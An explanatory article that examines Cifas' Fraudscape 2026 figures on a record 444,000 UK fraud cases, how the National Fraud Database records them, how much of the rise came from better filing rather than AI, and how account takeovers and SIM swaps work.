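# Fraudscape 2026: the UK's record 444,000 fraud cases and the part AI played in them

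## What is the National Fraud Database, and what counts as a case?

Cifas is a British not-for-profit organisation that runs the National Fraud Database (NFD), in which banks, phone companies, insurers, retailers and other organisations share records of fraud and suspected fraud. Each member enters the cases it finds and can search those entered by other members. Cifas publishes an annual report on these records, called Fraudscape. The 2026 edition, published on 12 March 2026, covers 2025. Its press release, Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), reports more than 444,000 cases for the year, the highest total ever and 6% more than in 2024.

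Cifas also linked the rise to artificial intelligence. Its chief executive, Mike Haley, said AI was "accelerating crime that is increasingly digital, organised and international", and Cifas cited impersonations, fake documents and invented identities that criminals can now produce quickly and in bulk. The release gives no figure for how many of the 444,000 cases involved AI. This is partly because of what members write down when they file a case, which also determines what the record total means.

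### Who the members are

The push for a shared database came from Detective Superintendent Graham Balchin, who urged lenders at a credit industry seminar in 1987 to stop treating fraud as a competitive issue and to stop relying on the police alone to deal with it. On 5 November 1988, seven retail credit providers launched the Credit Industry Fraud Avoidance System, now called Cifas. According to Cifas's timeline, members entered 5,752 items in the first year. At the 2025 rate of more than 1,200 cases a day, members would enter that many in less than five days.

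Cifas's membership has grown and become more varied. By 1998 it had 160 members, including banks, building societies, retailers and telecoms firms. Insurers began to join in 1999, and the Legal Services Commission became the first public body to join in 2010. More recently, Amazon and the first cryptocurrency and gaming members have joined. Cifas now has nearly 800 members.

Cifas' membership comes close to covering the whole financial sector. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of official figures, found that members include all the major banks and around 90% of the companies that issue plastic cards. It still called the picture partial, because some financial firms belong neither to Cifas nor to UK Finance, the banking trade body that collects its own fraud figures. Shops and lenders outside Cifas don't file cases to the database.

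### The four main types of case

Cifas calls an account, policy or other product a "facility", a term that appears in the names of two of its case types. You can tell the four main types apart by whether the account already existed and whether the person behind the fraud is who they claim to be.

| | An impostor, or an invented person | The genuine person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applying for something new | Identity fraud | False application |
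| Using an existing account | Facility takeover | Misuse of facility |

Most cases fit the grid, though it simplifies the definitions in Cifas' August 2026 release, *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*.

Identity fraud means using someone's stolen details, or a made-up identity, usually to open an account or get a product. A criminal might take out a phone contract in the name of a stranger whose address and date of birth leaked from a shop's customer list. Facility takeover, which the press mostly calls account takeover, means taking control of an account the victim already holds. For example, a criminal might use a password that the victim typed into a fake delivery website to log in to her online shopping account, change the address and order a laptop.

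In a false application, someone applies in his own name but lies or leaves out something important, for example by adding £15,000 to his salary on a loan form. Misuse of facility is fraud by the genuine holder of an account. It includes money muling, where, for example, a student lets a stranger pay money into her bank account, then sends it on and keeps a cut.

Members can also record other cases, such as false insurance claims. But the four types made up nearly all filings in 2024, based on figures in Cifas' *Fraudscape 2025* (2025), the release for the previous edition.

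Members record fraud by their own staff in a separate system, the Insider Threat Database, whose cases do not count towards the NFD total. It covers employees and job applicants who, for example, take bribes or steal customer records. Members filed a little over 250 such cases in 2024.

### How a case gets into the database

Suppose a bank receives an online application for a credit card in the name of a man in Leeds, with a payslip attached. A fraud analyst there notices that the payslip has the same layout, and some of the same figures, as two others that arrived that month. (Cifas members reported in 2024 that the same document templates were circulating across several sectors, with small edits to the personal details.) She calls the man on a number from another source. He never applied for the card, so the bank turns the application down.

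The bank now has to decide whether it can file. It must already have told applicants, in a notice on its forms, how it may use and share their data. Beyond that, Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set out a standard of proof with four parts, and a case has to meet all of them:

1. The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or other financial crime.
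2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The conduct fits one of the case types.
4. The member has rejected, withdrawn or ended the product because of the fraud. Cifas makes exceptions where the member has a duty to provide the product, or where the person has already had its full benefit.

This standard is much lower than a criminal court's. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, noted in *DRN 3619227*, a decision on a complaint about Halifax, that a member needs neither proof of fraud nor a conviction to make an entry. But the member must have more than a suspicion and be able to produce its evidence, and people recorded on the database can challenge the entry.

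Members must file every case that meets the standard. Cifas, which runs the database, lets them search other firms' cases only in return for contributing their own.

So the bank creates a record with the personal details the fraudster used, which can include a name, address, phone number, email address and the IP address of a device. It selects a case type, here identity fraud, and a filing reason that describes more specifically what happened. In 2024, "false documentation" was the most common filing reason for false applications, accounting for 30% of them. The bank also records the man in Leeds as an innocent party. Cifas wants victims on the database for their own protection, provided that members clearly mark them as victims.

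A week later a phone company receives an application with the same name and email address. It searches the NFD and finds the bank's case. The phone company may not refuse the contract just because of this match. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* says that a member who gets a match must investigate and confirm whether the details on the application are correct. Another decision, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3140140*, gives the wording that other firms see on a victim's entry as "Cifas – Do Not Reject – Validation Required".

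If the phone company's own investigation turns up fraud, it files a case too. There are now two cases from one stolen identity.

Members searched Cifas' databases more than 49 million times in 2023. They mostly search when a new customer applies. They can also check existing customers, but fewer do so promptly. Cifas quotes a review of payment and account providers by the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, on the page for its alert service, *Vision*. Only one firm in the review was checking existing customers against the NFD in real time. Most of the others missed new fraud markers from other firms, in one case for more than two years.

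How long a record lasts depends on whom it concerns. Cifas keeps an entry about suspected fraudulent conduct for up to six years from the date of recording. A victim's marker, Cifas explains in its answers to consumers, stays for 13 months. (In 1990 cases stayed live for only six months.)

### What a count of filings measures

Each of the 444,000 cases is reasonably good evidence that a firm looked into an incident, concluded that someone had committed or attempted fraud, and usually cut off the product. Cifas checks a sample of records by asking members for the evidence behind them. The statistics regulator said in its *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* that these checks "seem robust and well established". Thousands of people a month also ask Cifas what information it holds on them, which reveals further errors.

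The total is harder to interpret because it includes both attempted and completed frauds, so the credit card that the bank refused in the example above counts as much as an emptied savings account. The total also isn't the number of victims or criminals. A thief who tries one stolen identity at five lenders can generate five cases, and one case can involve several people because members must file everyone whose conduct meets the standard.

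The total also depends on which companies belong to Cifas and how well they detect fraud. When a large company joins, the fraud it records starts to appear in the figures, though that fraud may not be new. The Office for National Statistics warns that data from Cifas and UK Finance cover only their members, so changes in membership make years harder to compare. A firm that buys better detection software, or starts checking its existing customers every day, will find and report more fraud. Cifas's director of intelligence, Stephen Dalton, attributed the rise in 2025 to "both the scale of offending and improved reporting by organisations".

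In 2025 Cifas introduced a new filing reason for money muling, "funds received – money muling", and members used it in more than 22,000 cases that year. In earlier years, members might have filed some of these cases under another reason and not filed others at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributed part of a further rise in muling cases in the first half of 2026 to the new filing reason and better detection.

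Cifas told the statistics regulator that members probably under-report somewhat, depending on their appetite for risk and whether they can meet the standard of proof. A bank that suspects a customer but lacks enough evidence to close the account does not file a case. Cifas thinks such incidents are a small share of the total.

Undetected fraud is a bigger unknown, and it matters especially for AI because firms could file fewer cases if AI makes forgeries better. Cifas reported in 2025 that some false documents were good enough to pass firms' verification checks. A forgery that passes every check produces no case unless something else reveals it later.

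The figures are most useful for comparisons within the database, such as which products criminals target or which type of case is growing, though readers need to know whether Cifas has changed its labels. They are a poor guide to how much fraud there is in the UK.

### Filings and intelligence

Cifas says Fraudscape combines data from its two databases with "intelligence" from members, partners and law enforcement. This intelligence is roughly what fraud investigators and police officers say they are seeing. Much of it comes from meetings. In 2023, Cifas organised 24 sessions of its Organised Fraud and Intelligence Group, where members and police exchange information about current threats.

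Cifas also has a formal channel, the Cifas Intelligence Service, for information that falls outside the criteria for a database filing. A member with enough evidence to file a case must file it, not just pass it on as intelligence. To accept an intelligence report, Cifas needs only to think it likely that the report describes a potential risk to members, that some information links the people named to that risk, and that there is enough to justify further analysis. Members may not use this intelligence as any part of their grounds for refusing someone a product or a job. Cifas normally keeps personal data from the service for up to 18 months, compared with six years for a filed case.

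Intelligence is still useful because investigators usually notice a new trick well before anyone creates a filing reason for it. A fraud team that has just encountered its first cloned voice, for example, has learned something it couldn't have found in a table of case types. But nobody can count fraud by adding up such reports, because ten firms may describe the same gang, and one spectacular fake may get more discussion than a thousand dull ones.

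What Cifas says about AI is based mostly on this second kind of evidence. The filing reasons it names in its press releases describe what a fraudster did, but not which tools they used. For example, the label "false documentation" doesn't show whether the forger used an image generator or an ordinary PDF editor. In its annual review, Cifas relayed members' reports that they had seen more AI-generated images and manipulated voices used to get past biometric checks in 2023. Cifas' *AI fuels surge in identity fraud, as people sell their personal information* (2025), the release for the first half of 2025, calls AI "a consistent driver" of the 217,000 cases in those six months, but gives no number of cases in which members had found that AI was used.

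Case filings and intelligence can suggest different trends. In the first half of 2026, filings for "false identity" fell by 35% from a year earlier. In the same report, Cifas wrote that its intelligence showed growing concern about synthetic identities, which criminals assemble from invented details or a mix of real and invented ones. Perhaps the fakes had improved and firms were catching fewer of them. Perhaps criminals had gone back to impersonating real people, which would fit a 12% rise in cases where the impostor used the victim's true address. Or synthetic identities may still have been rare, despite investigators' concern.

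Press reports tend to mix counts of filings with claims about AI. For example, Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025* says that the availability of generative AI tools fuelled the year's more than 242,000 identity fraud cases. That figure is a count of filings, and it was 3% lower than the year before. The article gives no count to support its claim about generative AI.

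## Which frauds made up the 444,000 cases, and which made the total rise?

Identity fraud was by far the most common type of case in 2025, although members filed slightly fewer identity fraud cases than in 2024. The total rose because of growth in misuse of facility, in which the genuine holder of an account uses it for fraud.

The table below combines the exact counts in Crowdfund Insider's *UK Fraud Cases Surge to All-Time High* (2026) with the rounded figures in Cifas's releases for 2024 and 2025. The row for false applications and other cases is the total minus the three larger types, so it is approximate.

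| Type of case | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity fraud | almost 250,000 | 242,003 | −3% | 54% |
| Misuse of facility | over 74,000 | over 106,000 | +43% | 24% |
| Facility takeover | over 74,000 | 78,387 | +6% | 18% |
| False applications and others | about 23,000 | about 18,600 | about −20% | 4% |
| Total | about 421,000 | 444,993 | +6% | 100% |

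Account takeover was the third most common type of fraud, with about a third as many cases as identity fraud and nearly 28,000 fewer than misuse of facility. Summaries of these figures often wrongly call it the most common. The mistake may come from the order of Cifas's press release, which covers takeover before the other types, or from its combined figure for identity fraud and takeover, which was 72% of cases. Identity fraud made up three quarters of that combined figure.

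### Where the extra 24,000 cases came from

Members filed about 24,000 more cases in 2025 than in 2024. Misuse of facility rose by about 32,000 cases, so all other categories combined must have fallen by about 8,000. Takeover rose by a little over 4,000, but identity fraud fell by between 7,000 and 8,000, and false applications and the remaining small categories together fell by 4,000 or 5,000.

Cifas's press release doesn't give the number of false applications in 2025. There were over 21,000 in 2024, and all the cases outside the three big types came to at most 18,600 in 2025. Even if all of those were false applications, the number must have fallen by at least 11%.

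If misuse of facility had stayed at its 2024 level, the total number of cases would have fallen by 8,000 in 2025, to about 413,000, instead of rising to a record 444,000.

Identity fraud and takeover, the two types that involve an impostor, fell from a combined total of about 324,000 cases to about 320,000, and from 77% to 72% of all filings. This weakens the idea that AI-driven impersonation produced the record. False applications, which often include forged payslips and bank statements, also fell.

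This arithmetic doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Identity fraud might have fallen further without it, or criminals might have used AI in a larger share of a slightly smaller number of cases. AI could also have raised the misuse figures indirectly. Suppose a scammer clones a young woman's voice and phones her father, who sends £3,000 to the account he is given. Because he made the payment himself from his own account, his bank has no case of someone impersonating a customer. The account that received the money belongs to a money mule, and if the mule's bank can show that the mule acted knowingly, it files a case of misuse of facility. Enough scams like that would raise the misuse count. This is plausible, but Cifas's releases contain no count of such cases, and it is a different claim from the one about fake documents and invented identities.

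### What the new filing reason did to the total

Part of the jump in misuse may come from the new filing reason for money muling, which members used in over 22,000 cases.

The 22,000 mule cases are part of the 106,000 cases of misuse of facility, although Cifas introduced them with the words "in addition". If they were separate, adding them to the 242,003 identity frauds, 78,387 takeovers and 106,000 cases of misuse would give 448,390, about 3,400 more than the total for the year, even before counting false applications. Cifas's August 2026 release confirms the overlap, because it gives mule activity as a share of misuse of facility.

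Simply subtracting the 22,000 cases would leave misuse at about 84,000, an increase of 14% instead of 43%. The overall total would be about 423,000, less than 1% above 2024.

But the subtraction only works if members would have filed none of those cases under the old labels, and Cifas already counted more than 34,000 filings of suspected mule activity in 2024. Suppose a bank notices £2,000 from a scam victim passing through a student's account, investigates and closes the account. In 2024 it would have filed the case under one of the existing reasons for misuse. If it files the same case under the new label in 2025, that label's count goes up by one but the total doesn't change.

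So the new filing reason added between zero and 22,000 cases to the total. The exact number depends on how many of the mule cases would otherwise have gone unfiled, and Cifas's published figures don't separate those cases from the rest.

The 34,000 mule filings of 2024 and the 22,000 of 2025 probably measure different things, so comparing them doesn't help either. If they were comparable, muling would have fallen by a third in a year when misuse of facility rose by 43%, which seems unlikely. The 2024 figure appears to cover any filing with signs of muling, whichever reason the member chose, while the 2025 figure covers only cases under the new label, which members may not have had for the whole year.

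Even without all 22,000 of those cases, misuse of facility grew by about 10,000, more than twice as much as takeover. Some of that growth was in products other than bank accounts. According to Cifas, bank accounts made up 73% of misuse cases in the first half of 2025. Misuse of bank accounts had risen by 20%, while misuse as a whole had risen by 35%. These figures imply that misuse of other products, such as credit cards and loans, roughly doubled, from about 7,000 cases to about 14,000.

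Some of these will be mules too, since the new label also covers credit cards, prepaid cards and money transfer accounts. Others have nothing to do with muling, since someone who takes out a loan in their own name and never means to repay it is also misusing a facility. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2024* reported that misuse of loans rose 82% in 2023, which Cifas connected with the cost of living and people trying to avoid payments.

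### More fraud, or more filing?

Cifas's director of intelligence did not say how much of the rise came from more offending and how much from better reporting. There is good evidence that reporting had a lot of room to improve.

It comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which collected data on money mules whose accounts firms had closed. Between January 2022 and September 2023, 25 firms removed 194,084 mules. The FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database* (2025) reports that the firms had filed only 37% of them to the NFD. That leaves about 122,000 unfiled mules, or roughly 70,000 a year, which is almost as many as the 73,000 or so misuse cases of every kind that members filed in 2023.

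Many of those people did not belong in the database. To file a mule, a firm must be able to show that the customer knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime, and firms told the FCA that this is hard to prove. Still, when the FCA reviewed a sample of cases that firms had decided not to file, it disagreed with nearly a third of the decisions. Some firms' internal rules excluded whole groups of cases, such as attempted frauds, customers of certain ages or losses below a set amount. Filing rates also varied widely, with one firm filing 6% of the mules it removed and some filing more than 66%.

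If a third of all the unfiled mule cases met the standard of proof, firms were leaving out about 23,000 valid cases a year, close to the whole increase in the NFD total in 2025. The calculation is very rough, since the regulator reviewed cases at only 13 firms and did not present them as a representative sample. But it shows that a change in filing habits could produce a record total without any change in crime.

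The timing also fits. The FCA published its review on 23 January 2025 and told firms to file every mule case that met the standard. Cifas (2025) welcomed the review the same day and offered to keep helping members improve. The new filing reason took effect that year, and misuse of facility rose by 43% after barely changing for two years.

Growth in membership is a weaker explanation. Cifas had over 775 members when it released the 2024 figures and nearly 800 when it released the 2025 figures. (Its website still said over 775 in autumn 2026, so the real increase may be smaller.) If 25 organisations had joined and each had filed the 2024 average of about 540 cases, they would have added 13,500 cases, more than half of the rise. New members probably filed fewer than that, because the major banks, which file in large volumes, had already joined, and newcomers are likely to be much smaller. Most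 misuse cases also concern bank accounts, which existing members already largely covered. Companies House, the register of UK companies, is a large newcomer, but it joined only in September 2026, too late to affect the 2025 figures.

Independent evidence supports the idea that offending increased. Banks' count of confirmed payment fraud rose by 11% in 2025 to a record 4.06 million cases, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026), an article on the banking trade body's annual report. Moving more stolen money generally takes more accounts, so some of the increase in mules was probably real. The evidence doesn't show how many of the 32,000 extra misuse cases were new crime and how many were newly recorded crime. But the size of the filing gap and the sudden jump after two flat years make it hard to believe that crime alone caused the rise.

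### The annual totals since 2021

A longer series makes 2025 look less unusual. The table's figures are rounded. The 2021 figures and the 2023 takeover figure are calculated backwards from the changes that Cifas reported in *Fraudscape 2023* (2023) and the next edition.

| Year | Total | Identity fraud | Misuse of facility | Facility takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 360,000 | 226,000 | 79,000 | 37,000 |
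| 2022 | 409,000 | 277,000 | 70,000 | 37,000 |
| 2023 | 374,000 | 237,000 | 73,000 | 42,000 |
| 2024 | 421,000 | 250,000 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| 2025 | 445,000 | 242,000 | 106,000 | 78,000 |

Cifas also announced record totals in 2022 and 2024, but the total fell by about 35,000 in 2023. The 2025 figure is 9% above that of 2022, an average rise of less than 3% a year, and 22% above the pre-pandemic level of about 364,000.

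A different type of fraud drove each rise in the total. In 2022 it was identity fraud, which grew by 51,499 cases while the total grew by 48,840. Identity fraud then fell by about 40,000 cases in 2023, which brought the total down. The main change in 2024 was in takeover, which rose by 76%, or about 32,000 cases. Identity fraud also rose that year, but by less than it had fallen in 2023. Misuse of facility hardly grew in 2024 but accounted for the whole rise in 2025.

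If any recent year looks like a surge in impersonation, it is 2024 rather than 2025. Identity fraud and account takeover together made up about 44,000 of the 47,000 cases added in 2024. AI impersonation would show up in these types of fraud, but their growth is only weak evidence of it, because a criminal with a stolen password doesn't need AI to take over a phone account.

Identity fraud has also never returned to its 2022 peak of 277,234 cases, and members filed 13% fewer than that in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most people gained easy access to tools for generating convincing text, pictures and voices only after that, although Cifas reported that members had begun to see selfies with swapped faces in 2022. If those tools had caused a large rise in detected identity fraud, it should appear in the figures for 2023 to 2025, though these don't include fraud that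 went undetected.

### The first half of 2026

The pattern of 2025 then reversed. Between January and June 2026 identity fraud grew quickly and misuse of facility shrank.

Subtracting Cifas's January to June figures from its annual totals gives the figures for the rest of each year. For the first half of 2024, the total comes from Cifas (2024), the identity fraud count from Which?'s *ID fraud is on the rise* and the takeover count from Credit Connect's *Reported fraud cases increases by 15%* (2024). Payment Expert's *UK identity fraud rises as criminals target payment products* (2026) gives the exact identity fraud and takeover counts for 2026, 129,490 and 39,878. Two of the misuse figures are estimates. The 38,000 is based on the 35% rise that Cifas reported a year later, and the 44,000 on its statement that about 13,000 mule cases were 30% of all misuse. Many of the inputs are rounded,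 so any number in the table could be off by about a thousand.

| | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity fraud | 127,000 | 122,000 | 118,000 | 124,000 | 129,000 |
| Misuse of facility | 38,000 | 36,000 | 51,000 | 55,000 | 44,000 |
| Facility takeover | 37,000 | 37,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 214,000 | 207,000 | 217,000 | 228,000 | 220,000 |

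The total rose by only about 3,000 cases, or a little over 1%, compared with the first half of 2025. Identity fraud rose 9%, or about 11,000 cases, and made up 59% of all filings, the same share as in 2024. Takeover rose 5%, or about 2,000 cases, while misuse of facility fell by about 7,000. The fall in misuse doesn't depend on the estimate, because *Mortgage fraud increases across all categories* (Ahmed, 2026) also notes that Cifas had reported an overall decrease.

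Identity fraud was about 7% lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, so most of the growth in 2026 was a recovery, and the new figure is only about 2% higher than that of early 2024. The 2025 fall is hard to reconcile with the title of Cifas's mid-2025 release, which credited AI with a surge in identity fraud, although the release did list sharp rises in particular sectors, such as gambling and public services. After the annual figures came out, the consumer organisation Which? saw signs that identity fraud was beginning to decline, but by then it was already growing again.

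Cifas reported that money mule cases rose by 69% in the first half of 2026, to more than 13,000, which implies about 7,700 in the first half of 2025. That is less than half of what members filed in an average six months of 2024, when Cifas counted muling the old way. It is much more likely that the 7,700 covers only the early use of the new label than that muling had collapsed. If so, members filed another 14,000 or so cases under the label in the second half of 2025, and the 13,000 in early 2026 is no increase on that. The 69% rise would then come from comparing a period when members were still getting used to the label with one when they had adopted it.

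Over the same twelve months, misuse cases outside the mule count fell by about 12,000, from 43,000 to 31,000. Some of that fall is probably relabelling, as members moved cases they once filed under other reasons to the new reason. But the mule count grew by only about 5,000, so relabelling can explain less than half of the fall. The rest is hard to explain if reporting simply got better in 2025, because better reporting should last. Firms may have finished working through a backlog of old mule accounts after the FCA's criticism, or fewer customers may have been misusing their accounts, but the published counts don't show which.

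The 2026 total may not pass 2025's, although Payment Expert described fraud as on track to do so. First-half cases have set a record every year since 2024, but doubling the 220,000 cases from the first half of 2026 gives 440,000, slightly below the 2025 total. To beat that total, members would have to file about 225,000 cases between July and December 2026. They filed 228,000 in those months of 2025 but only 207,000 in 2024.

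### Did criminals move from identity fraud to takeover?

Cifas said the fall in identity fraud in 2025 was "a shift in tactics, rather than a reduction in harm", with criminals moving towards account takeover, especially of mobile phone accounts. Haley repeated the point in his introduction to the full report, as Biometric Update noted. Someone with a stranger's personal details can use them to apply for a new phone contract, which means passing the checks for new customers, or to get into the stranger's existing contract and order a handset on it.

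Between 2022 and 2025, identity fraud fell by about 35,000 cases and takeover rose by about 41,000. These totals look like a shift from one to the other, but the two changes came at different times. Most of the fall in identity fraud was in 2023, when takeover grew by only 5,000. Takeover rose sharply in 2024, when identity fraud was growing too.

The figures for 2025 alone, which Cifas was explaining, fit the theory less well. Takeover grew by a little over 4,000 cases and identity fraud fell by more than 7,000, so even if every additional takeover replaced an identity fraud, about 3,000 cases of the fall would need another explanation. The half-year figures fit even less well, because identity fraud dropped by about 9,000 cases in the first six months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while takeover rose by just 1%. Both then picked up in the second half and kept rising into 2026.

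Cifas described a shift towards phone accounts, and criminals certainly did turn to them. It reported that the telecoms sector accounted for 69% of account takeovers in the first half of 2025, up from 40% in 2024. The number of takeovers hardly changed, so takeovers of other kinds of account must have fallen by thousands. A good part of the shift therefore seems to have come from criminals who had previously taken over other accounts, such as shopping accounts.

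Members in the phone sector recorded more identity fraud in 2025 as well as more account takeovers. Biometric Update, drawing on the full report, listed communications among the five sectors where identity fraud rose, along with banking, insurance, plastic cards and online retail. If criminals had stopped applying for phone contracts in stolen names and begun hijacking existing ones instead, phone companies should have filed fewer identity frauds. Some criminals surely did switch methods, and a gang may have dropped loan applications in one sector to take over phone accounts in another.

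## How do criminals take over accounts?

In most account takeovers, a criminal obtains someone's personal details, uses them to get into an account, changes the settings so the owner won't notice, and then orders goods or moves money. Phone accounts are the most common target because they can give the criminal an expensive handset and control of the victim's phone number, which receives the security codes for many other accounts.

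### From a leaked password to a stolen laptop

Many criminals get the details by phishing. They send an email or text that seems to come from a bank, a shop or a delivery firm, with a link to a copy of its website, where the victim types in a password or card number. Phishing was the most common way of taking control of accounts in 2024, according to *Fraud climbs*, Rowe's article on Cifas's annual report for that year. Members also told Cifas that some fraudsters used fake LinkedIn accounts to work on a target over a long period.

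Criminals can also use passwords from data breaches, in which hackers copy a company's customer records. Suppose a man uses the same email address and password for a cycling forum and an electronics shop. Hackers break into the forum, and his login ends up on a list with a million others. A criminal's program then tries every login on the list at the shop. This is called credential stuffing, and it works because so many people reuse passwords. If one login in a thousand succeeds, a list of a million gets the criminal into a thousand accounts.

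A shop may notice a flood of failed logins, so some criminals have slowed their bots down to look "more human", according to Cifas' *From hot tubs and laptops to phones and watches* (2024), a release about online shopping. Successful logins are harder to spot because the password is correct.

Once criminals get into an account, they have to keep the customer from interfering. In 2024 Cifas described criminals who quickly changed the security details and locked the customer out, but a customer who can't log in will probably call the shop. In its release on the 2025 figures, Cifas described a stealthier approach, in which criminals switch off alerts and change the account details gradually. A new phone number one week and a new delivery address the next could mean the customer is moving house. If both change ten minutes before an order for a £1,500 laptop, the shop has a much better reason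 to stop it.

The criminal then has the laptop sent to the new address and sells it through an online marketplace. The shop sees a purchase by someone who has been a customer for years, which makes a hijacked account harder to detect than a new one. The fraud consultant Archer (2025) makes the same point about bank accounts in *Expert reflections*. With the alerts switched off, the customer may not find out until the payment appears on his card statement.

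### What criminals gain from each kind of account

Mobile phone accounts, online shopping accounts and personal credit cards, in that order, made up about 90% of takeovers in 2025.

A criminal who takes over a phone account can order a new handset and sell it while the monthly payments go on the victim's bill. The account doesn't need to have any money in it, because the phone company supplies the handset on credit. Filings for unauthorised upgrades rose by 96% in 2024, according to Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025). The criminal may also be able to take over the victim's number and use it to get into bank and email accounts.

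Takeovers of phone accounts had already been rising. Cifas' *Criminals impersonating telecoms customers is increasing rapidly* (2024) reports over 17,000 cases in 2023, after a 59% rise in filings from the telecoms sector. The number doubled to about 36,000 in 2024, which was 48% of the 74,256 takeovers recorded in Experian and Cifas' *Unwrapping Fraud*. Cifas members filed another 26,166 in the first half of 2025.

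Online shopping accounts often have a payment card saved in them, so a criminal who gets in can buy things without knowing the card number. Cifas listed phones, watches, laptops, bikes and hot tubs among the popular purchases. The criminal can also use the customer's past orders to see what a normal purchase on that account looks like.

A criminal who takes over a credit card account can spend up to the victim's credit limit (Lipson, *ID theft and stolen accounts were big in 2025*). Which? (2026) describes a related fraud in which the criminal adds a victim's card to a digital wallet, such as Apple Pay, on his own phone. He can then pay in shops while the victim still has the card. Individual banks were losing between £2 million and £6 million a year this way. Cancelling the card doesn't always stop the fraud, because the card networks automatically send the replacement card's number to wallets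 that held the old one. Unless the bank breaks that link, the criminal may be able to use the new card before it reaches the victim.

Victims' ages vary by type of account. People aged 61 and over accounted for 32% of all takeovers in the first half of 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, which Archer links to scams involving phone accounts. In online shopping, more than half of the victims in early 2024 were between 30 and 50. Cifas suggested that criminals may prefer this age group because their credit profiles are more established.

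### The return to shopping accounts in 2026

Cifas reported that takeovers of online retail accounts rose by 84% and those of plastic cards by 59% in the first half of 2026. Online retail takeovers had fallen by 62% in the first half of 2025, according to Archer, who attributes the drop to better controls against password attacks. Most numbers in the table below are approximate because they are calculated from these percentages.

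| | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online retail takeovers | 13,700 | 5,200 | 9,600 |
| Telecoms takeovers | 15,100 | 26,200 | no figure in the release |
| All takeovers | 37,600 | 38,000 | 39,900 |

Even after the 84% rise, members filed about 30% fewer takeovers of shopping accounts than in early 2024. Filings had jumped 142% to that earlier level from about 5,700 in the first half of 2023. Criminals seem to go back and forth between targets as some become harder to attack and others easier.

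The table also shows the earlier move from shopping accounts to phone accounts. In the first half of 2025, telecoms cases rose by about 11,000 while online retail cases fell by about 8,500. The move was already under way in the second half of 2024, when phone accounts made up about 55% of takeovers. The 40% telecoms share that Cifas gave for 2024 matches only the first half of that year.

In 2026 at least some criminals seem to have moved in the other direction. Takeovers of shopping accounts rose by about 4,400, but all takeovers together rose by only about 1,900. Card takeovers rose too, so takeovers of the remaining kinds of account must have fallen by more than 2,500 in total. Phone accounts are the most likely source of the fall, because they were by far the largest group.

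### How a SIM swap defeats security codes

A SIM is the card, or in newer phones the built-in electronic version (an eSIM), that connects a phone to its number. Phone companies often move a number to a new SIM, for example when a customer loses a phone or changes provider. In an unauthorised SIM swap, a criminal poses as the customer and gets the company to move the number to a SIM the criminal controls. The victim's phone loses its signal, and the criminal receives the victim's calls and texts.

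Many banks and shops text customers a one-time code to check that the person logging in has the customer's phone. But the code goes to a phone number, not a particular device, and the phone company controls which SIM has that number. If a criminal tricks the phone company into moving the number to their own SIM, they receive the code and can use it to pass the check. Even customers with strong passwords can lose money this way, because many companies let people reset a forgotten password with a texted code.

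Chiara Cavaglieri, a researcher at Which?, has documented several British cases. Her *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud* describes how one victim, Ian, lost control of his phone number at the start of 2026. Criminals got into his email account, used it to reset his password with Vodafone, his phone company, and had his number moved to another provider. Around the same time, a caller claiming to work in Vodafone's fraud department asked Ian whether he had requested a SIM swap. He said no, but the transfer went ahead. The caller was probably a criminal keeping him on the line so that he couldn't alert Vodafone. The criminals took £500 from his bank account and bought more than £2,500 of Apple equipment through his PayPal account.

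In another case, criminals contacted the phone company Lebara through its online chat and repeatedly failed its security questions. Lebara still agreed to remove the customer's email address from her account. When the customer, whom Cavaglieri calls Beth, asked about a message confirming a SIM swap, an adviser told her it was a glitch and she should ignore it. The criminals then took over two bank accounts and her PayPal account and spent around £3,500. She later got the money back.

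Victims have little time to react. Cavaglieri's *Sim-swap scammers exploit weak email security, warns Which?* describes the case of Sarah, a theatre producer who got a text from her provider, Giffgaff, at 7pm about a SIM transfer. She quickly replied that she hadn't asked for it, but Giffgaff took eight hours to answer. Her phone stopped working within an hour, and the criminals got into her Amazon, Argos, eBay and Nectar loyalty accounts. Her bank blocked her card when they tried to buy iPhones.

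If Giffgaff and the other four companies were all Cifas members and each filed a case, Sarah's SIM swap would add five takeovers to the database, but only one would be counted as a SIM swap. The number of SIM swap filings can therefore understate how many takeovers depend on a stolen phone number.

### How fast are SIM swaps growing?

Cifas reported that unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 1,055% in 2024, to almost 3,000, then by 38% in 2025 and by 402% in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine put the number for that half-year at 4,109. The last increase looks much smaller when the 2025 cases are split into half-years.

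A 402% increase means the 2026 figure was 5.02 times the figure a year earlier, so members filed only about 820 SIM swaps in the first half of 2025. Adding 38% to the 2024 figure of almost 3,000 gives about 4,100 for all of 2025, which leaves about 3,300 for July to December. But Which? gives higher totals from Cifas, 3,645 for 2024 and 5,058 for 2025, which would leave about 4,240. These totals are probably better because they are exact and more recent. Members may have filed some of the 2024 cases after Cifas first announced that year's figure, but neither organisation explains the difference.

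| Period | Unauthorised SIM swaps |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 289 |
| 2024 | 3,645 (first reported as almost 3,000) |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | about 820 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | about 4,240 (3,300 using the earlier 2024 figure) |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 4,109 |

The big jump in SIM swaps came between the first and second halves of 2025. They then fell by about 3% in early 2026, or rose by about a quarter if the earlier figure for 2024 is right. The 402% increase is so large mainly because the first half of 2025 was unusually quiet, with fewer than half as many SIM swaps as an average six months of 2024. The number in early 2026 was a little more than double that average.

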